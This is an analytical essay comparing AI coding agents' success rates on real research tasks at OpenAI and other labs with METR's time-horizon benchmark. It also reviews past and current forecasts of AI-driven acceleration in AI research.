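AI companies can observe agents on work that no benchmark includes, because their staff give agents tasks every day. OpenAI published success rates for its researchers' tasks in September 2026 and updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its model Gemini Argon. Agents succeed far less often on these tasks than one would expect from METR's chart. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in how OpenAI and METR measure how long tasks take people.

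### How OpenAI estimated success

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents had succeeded or failed at the tasks researchers had given them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This excluded work of doubtful quality, so even this sample of real work leans towards verifiable tasks. If 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 46 percent of those succeed, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28 to 68 percent. OpenAI also left out any point on its success chart that came from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With exactly 50 sessions, a success rate near 50 percent still has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

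The November report used an updated method and gave the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The ratio of successes to failures nearly tripled for the shorter tasks and rose 3.6-fold for the longer ones. Agents therefore improved more on the longer tasks, as METR's chart would suggest.

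Agents complete many more tasks if a person steps in. OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was already true in March, when agents completed 13 percent of such tasks alone, then the total success rate, with or without help, was more than 26 percent. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from reports that used different methods. A researcher who already checks on an agent may not mind correcting it once.

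OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the October success rates keep falling at the same pace for longer tasks, agents working alone would complete about 17 percent of three-day tasks. That is far from dependable, but it does not contradict the announcement, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction.

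### Success varies as much by kind of work as by length

OpenAI also broke down its agents' unaided success rates by kind of work. The figures cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models, with 72 percent for technical questions and 29 percent for building training and evaluation environments.

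A change in staff behaviour supports the high rate for technical questions without relying on an AI classifier. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts rose to make up for the drop.

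With success rates this uneven, the average depends heavily on what people delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 75 percent of easy requests and 27 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy requests rises from 20 to 40 percent, the average success rate rises from 37 to 46 percent, even though the agent has not improved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise since March. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures.

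### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used the companies' charts to find the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, which was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compared these with the horizons that the Epoch Capabilities Index implies at five points per doubling. Those were roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long.

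A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a 100-fold gap. His more important argument is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. But the trend predicts only about one doubling in those four months, and a factor of two is within the usual uncertainty of a single 80% horizon, so the slowdown would have to last longer to be convincing.

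Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. The gap would be larger without this adjustment. The adjustment seems fair for impossible requests, which no person could complete either. It is less clearly fair for ambiguous ones, because a good colleague would ask what the researcher meant, and an agent that guesses instead has a weakness. Naam describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so his figures for the two companies may not be directly comparable.

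His adjustments do not include one for errors in the estimated human times. These errors make 80% horizons too short, and Barry puts the shortfall at perhaps 20 percent in METR's data. The effect could be larger in OpenAI's data, where every human time is an estimate.

The predicted horizons are uncertain too. If a model scores 15 index points above the last one METR could measure well, its horizon is eight times as long at five points per doubling, but only 5.7 times as long at six. The gap between the charts and real work does not depend on this conversion, however. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's chart in early 2026. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure, even though OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

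Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable detail. Anthropic does publish the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The share can also rise because staff use Claude more, so it cannot be converted into a success rate or a time horizon.

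### Two horizons from OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough check of Naam's argument. Their geometric midpoints are √(2 × 4), or 2.83 hours, and √(4 × 8), or 5.66 hours, which are exactly one doubling apart.

In March the odds of success were 0.30 at the first midpoint, 2.83 hours, and 0.15 at the second, which is twice as long. Because doubling the task length halved the odds, the logistic curve has a slope of about 1. Its 50% horizon is therefore 2.83 × 0.30 hours, or 51 minutes, and its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, about 13 minutes.

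In October the odds of success were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the task length now cut them by only 37 percent. The 50% horizon was 2.2 hours. Reaching 80 percent success, or odds of 4, required halving that length three times, which put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. Over the seven months, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would take about 19 months to double it.

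The 80% horizons are far outside the range of the data. The shortest task in either band takes two hours, more than seven times the October estimate of 16 minutes. Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's data, which shows how risky such an extrapolation is.

Rounding in the published rates is enough to obscure whether the 80% horizon grew or shrank. A published rate of 46 percent could be anything from 45.5 to 46.5 percent. Within such limits, the 80% horizon could have grown from 9 minutes to 20 or shrunk from 17 to 12. The 50% horizon is much more stable because 46 percent is already close to 50, and its doubling time stays between about four and six months despite the rounding.

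Two other reasonable ways of drawing the curves give faster growth at 80 percent:

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each month | 51 min to 2.2 h | 13 to 16 min | 5.0 months | 19 months |
| Separate slopes, one task in ten impossible | 60 min to 3.0 h | 15 to 26 min | 4.4 months | 9 months |
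| One slope for both months | 37 min to 2.5 h | 7 to 28 min | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

If one task in ten is impossible, no agent can score above 90 percent, and this limit holds back strong agents more than weak ones. As agents improve, the 80% horizon therefore seems to grow more slowly than it would if every task were possible.

Barry and Fithian both found that a common slope predicted METR's results better than separate ones. Applied to OpenAI's figures, a common slope comes within 1.5 percentage points of all four published rates and gives a doubling time almost identical to METR's 3.6 months at both thresholds. The rates in these two bands therefore fit Naam's slowdown and METR's trend about equally well.

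Success rates on short tasks would distinguish between separate slopes and a shared slope. Unaided success on 15-minute tasks rises only from 77 percent in March to 81 percent in October with separate slopes, but from 68 to 87 percent with a shared one. Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes fits the separate slopes better, especially as he had already adjusted it upwards. So OpenAI's 80% horizon is probably short, but whether it grew slowly depends on the March success rates on short tasks, which may have been lower than the separate slopes imply.

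### Experts' hours and newcomers' hours

METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's researchers already know their own code. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times faster than a newcomer. Dividing METR's horizons by ten reduces the 33-fold gap to 3.3 and the 41-fold gap to 4.1, which is about two doublings, or seven months at METR's recent pace. At 50 percent success, GPT-6 Astra's horizon falls from 40 hours to 4, just under twice the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's October figures.

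A factor of ten is plausible for OpenAI but has not been measured there. Kwa and colleagues found factors of 5 to 18 on METR's internal software, which would shrink Naam's gaps to somewhere between 2 and 8.

This explanation holds only if OpenAI's time estimates are for someone who already knows the project. The AI classifier that estimates times from requests might instead be estimating how long a competent programmer new to the code would take. OpenAI's hours would then be roughly comparable to METR's, and the correction would be unnecessary. OpenAI could test this by asking researchers to time themselves on a random sample of the tasks they would otherwise delegate, then comparing those times with the classifier's estimates.

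METR finds that its costlier tasks give results closer to OpenAI's, with similar doubling times. This suggests that the choice of tasks explains some of the gap, and that performance on real work is delayed rather than improving at a permanently slower rate. If real-work horizons instead doubled every five months while METR's doubled every 3.6 months, the ratio between them would double about every 13 months.

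### Do people delegate harder tasks as agents improve?

A researcher who sees an agent succeed may give it a harder task next time. The agent's success rate could then stay flat or fall even as the agent improved, so measured progress on real work would be slower than progress on a fixed benchmark.

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Some of that increase would occur even if the typical request stayed the same, because someone who makes more requests is more likely to make a long one.

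OpenAI compares tasks of similar estimated length, so longer requests alone can't explain slow growth in its success rates. Tasks of the same length would have to be getting harder. OpenAI's September report offers some support for this. It found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level work as well as longer tasks, although high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced.

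Success rates can also rise as researchers learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them. Researchers may also write clearer instructions, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the model. Nobody can tell from the published averages which effect is stronger. OpenAI could separate them by saving a few hundred requests from March, along with the code as it then stood, and giving them to each new model. A widening gap between the success rates on saved and current requests would show how much the choice of tasks had changed.

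Naam's slowdown at 80 percent would require the short tasks in particular to have become harder. This may have happened if researchers who trust an agent combine ten routine fixes into one long request and submit only the awkward ones as separate short tasks. That is speculation, but it can be tested with the same fixed set of requests.

### Do agents save developers time?

A success rate does not show whether the person who delegated the task saved any time. METR tested whether AI tools save developers time in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they already knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

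The developers took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

The slowdown can be reconciled with METR's chart, because a model can do well on the chart and still slow an expert down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and the developers' tasks took about two hours on average. If a newcomer would need five times as long, a typical one would count as a ten-hour task on METR's scale. With a slope of 1, the model would succeed at one in eleven such tasks. Delegating a task would then save the developer time only if checking the result took less than 11 minutes. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the developers mostly worked alongside the AI instead of handing over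 whole tasks.

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

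METR considered these results unreliable and thought the real benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI probably helps most with those. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR has also tried to estimate time savings by automatically analysing coding agents' transcripts.

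Agents have improved considerably since both trials. OpenAI's October figures imply that they complete about half of two-hour tasks on their own, so delegating one would save time if checking the result took less than an hour. On work where agents succeed only a quarter of the time, such as code for serving models, checking would have to take less than half an hour. This assumes that a failed attempt wastes only the time spent checking it and that no hidden mistakes need repair later.

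OpenAI's researchers think the agents help. In a survey, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means a team of six with agents gets at least as much done as a team of ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. But the question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's first trial believed they were working faster when they were slower.

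## How well have past extrapolations predicted later models?

When METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon on the chart, at about an hour. The table extends the trend line from that model's release in late February 2025 to the release dates of later models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon on the line | METR's measurement | Ratio |
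|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 42 min | 2 h 17 min | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h 26 min | 4 h 49 min | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 h 5 min | 11 h 59 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 h 46 min | at least 16 h | at least 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 6 h 30 min | about 40 h | about 6 |

The extrapolated line was too low every time, and the error grew. GPT-6 Astra reached a working week about a year and a half before the extrapolated date.

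Changes in METR's tasks explain part of the gap. The first two measurements come from the original suite and the others from later versions. The January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 percent. If it raised Claude Opus 4.6's by the same percentage, Opus 4.6's horizon on the original suite would be about 7 hours 45 minutes, still 2.5 times what the line predicted.

At 80 percent success, the trend line stayed accurate for longer. Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes, it predicts GPT-5's 25 minutes almost exactly. Claude Opus 4.5's first published figure, 27 minutes, fell below the line. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* in early 2026 noticed this, and one thought progress had begun to slow. But in April 2026, METR's data put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, when the line predicted only 57 minutes. Naam reports a somewhat higher figure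 of four hours for the model.

### A backtest with eight later models

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it, includes a formal version of this test. It fitted a straight line to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024, before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The next eight frontier models all had longer 50% horizons than the line predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6.

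Eight misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than eight independent misses would be, because the models attempted the same tasks and a single change of slope around the end of 2024 would put all of them above the old line. Malo and colleagues also used METR's revised measurements, which a forecaster in early 2025 did not have. They warn that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result, and that the result does not show progress will keep accelerating.

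They also extended two trends into the future. One was fitted to models since 2023 and has a doubling time of 129 days, and the other was fitted to models since 2019.

| Threshold | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours), 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours), 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Working month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
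| Working year (2,000 hours), 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

For tasks that take a person a working month, at 50 percent success, the interval around the first date runs from April 2027 to February 2028. That interval accounts only for which models happened to be included, not for uncertainty about the tasks. Raising the success threshold to 80 percent delays the forecast date by 12 months on the faster trend and 21 months on the slower one.

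METR's November results tested the first row, although on a new suite where most of the human times are estimates. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was about three months ahead of the faster trend, which is less than one doubling, and 14 months ahead of the slower one. The slower trend was less accurate because it was based on a longer record, which averaged the recent pace with years of slower growth.

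### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a post arguing that time horizons might be doubling faster than every seven months. A few days later, OpenAI's newest models matched the post's faster curve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures*, whose author had helped write the post. This was weak evidence at the time, because METR's estimate for any one model can be off by a factor of two, but later models confirmed the faster growth.

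Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026, described in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, missed in both directions. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress had been faster, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. A few weeks later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours.

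GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is at the top of her first forecast range and well below her second forecast. Another doubling before the end of December would raise it only to 80 hours. The first forecast relied too much on the long-run slope, and the second reacted to a measurement with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In her defence, she doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the year's best models, and METR's new suite is more open-ended than the one she had in mind.

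In January, Cotra also gave a 10 percent chance that AI would do all AI research without humans by the end of 2026. That has not happened, as one would expect from a 10 percent forecast.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that doubling times would begin to lengthen that year and return to seven months in 2027. The 2027 prediction could still come true, but the 2026 one looks wrong. From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the horizon rose from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 40 hours, or one doubling every three and a half months.

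The same post expected AI to double the speed of research inside AI companies once horizons reached about six months of work, which it forecast for early 2028. METR found a speed-up of about that size at Anthropic in October 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about a week. Even with a perfect forecast of horizons, anyone relying on the six-month threshold would have predicted the speed-up too late.

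The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also made a cautious forecast, expecting AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, but its range of plausible values begins at 1.3, the top of his forecast. Ge and colleagues' S-curve, which put the fastest growth in June 2025, failed more clearly.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study gave little evidence about when AI could replace most workers, except that it counted against the most aggressive forecasts. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would have reached a working month in mid-2029, so the study seemed to rule out dates such as 2027. With the faster slope, the trend no longer seems to rule out those dates, but the article's warning against reading it as a forecast about jobs in general still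 applies.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) extends a benchmark trend to research as a whole, in a scenario where AI automates its own development during 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

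The forecast dates then moved later, and then partly back. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In January 2026, tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* reported that Kokotajlo had said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and had given a rough new estimate of 2030. Three months after releasing the model, the AI Futures Project moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason it gave was that it had switched to METR's revised task suite, so a change of tasks helped to bring the date forward.

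In November 2026 the group concluded that AI was already speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had imagined it would five months later. Progress is ahead of the scenario on that measure, but Naam finds it far behind on the length of real research tasks that agents complete. Both can be true, because agents may speed up researchers a great deal while still failing at most long tasks on their own.

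### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The evidence for the speed-up comes mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), from about 15 points a year to about 29. Naam reports that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, the acceleration would shorten the doubling time from four months to about two. METR's own chart does not show growth that fast, but it does not include the models responsible for the acceleration.

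Those models are unreleased. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models contradict that reading.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, and 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, in which case the speed-up is partly an illusion, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

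METR guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

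Other evidence points the same way but is harder to interpret. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their rating with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Anthropic had also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers produced more than twice as much, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. The factor of 12 deserves the least weight because it is self-reported, and developers in METR's first productivity trial misjudged their own productivity.

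Outsiders cannot check a majority of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, including the data behind METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the speed-up. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others a road map for going faster. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion objected that the report "is missing too much", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

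### AI's help or more spending?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If capability rises with the logarithm of inputs, its pace depends on how fast the inputs grow:

speed-up = ln(new yearly growth factor) / ln(old yearly growth factor).

Revenue pays for computing, data and staff, so its growth gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The average for 2024 and 2025 is about 3.9-fold. If inputs grew in step with revenue, the speed-up would be about 1.5-fold (ln 8 / ln 3.9) without any help from AI.

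That could account for much of an acceleration across the industry, but it explains Anthropic's acceleration less well. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year throughout, and total revenue grew faster mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Under this formula, a company whose inputs grew at a constant rate would show no acceleration. But inputs need not follow revenue, because investors also pay for computing and companies can move staff and chips between uses.

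METR's finding on training compute removes one input from the list but leaves staff, data and the computing used for experiments. METR also says it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.

New techniques are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these models in 2024, so this acceleration did not require automated AI researchers or a surge in spending. Most of it also falls within METR's earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, so it cannot easily explain a further speed-up afterwards.

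If spending caused the acceleration, progress should slow when spending growth slows. If AI's help caused it, progress should keep speeding up as the models improve, even if spending stays flat.

### The November 2026 dates

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

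They reached the date by several methods:

| What they extended or assumed | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste (judgment about which research to pursue), in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI multiplies their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
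| The growing speed-up from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because these methods draw heavily on METR's report, on data from Anthropic or on staff's own estimates, so one error could shift several dates together. METR's line reaches tasks of 200 hours in July 2027, the earliest month in the first row, but at 50 percent success and mostly on work that a program can grade. Using that line to forecast a lab without human researchers requires further assumptions about research taste, for which evidence is scarce.

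Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The last row keeps only the runs that match that speed-up, so it relies on the fastest few percent of runs from a model whose forecast had just missed. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

The more reliable the measurement, the more such a surprise should change a forecast. Suppose METR would report a figure like this 80 percent of the time if the true speed-up were 1.7 or more, and 10 percent of the time if it were smaller. Someone who had given the larger speed-up a 4 percent chance should then raise that to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096), or 25 percent, which still leaves the smaller speed-up more likely. Someone who had started at 30 percent would end at 77 percent.

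Zvi, who had expected an acceleration, made only minor changes to his views. In a later post on thezvi, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

### What could bend the line next

The line could steepen because AI helps with research, and also because very long tasks are often easier to divide. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging but can often split up a month-long project. Agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by assigning the parts to one another. One of her METR colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the time a large human team would need. By that measure, a project that would take one person a year may be only slightly harder than one that would take a month, so progress measured in one person's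 working time could become faster than exponential. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

*METR Time Horizons*, by contrast, expects limits on both reinforcement learning and total computing. It expects growth in computing to slow after 2030, when sustaining it would cost trillions of dollars. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Companies could also choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

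Even without the more exotic curves, a change in the doubling time soon changes the forecast. At the recent pace, the horizon would reach a working month in early July 2027. If horizons on METR's chart began doubling every two months, matching Anthropic's internal pace, they would reach that length in late March. If the doubling time returned to seven months, they would reach it around the start of February 2028.
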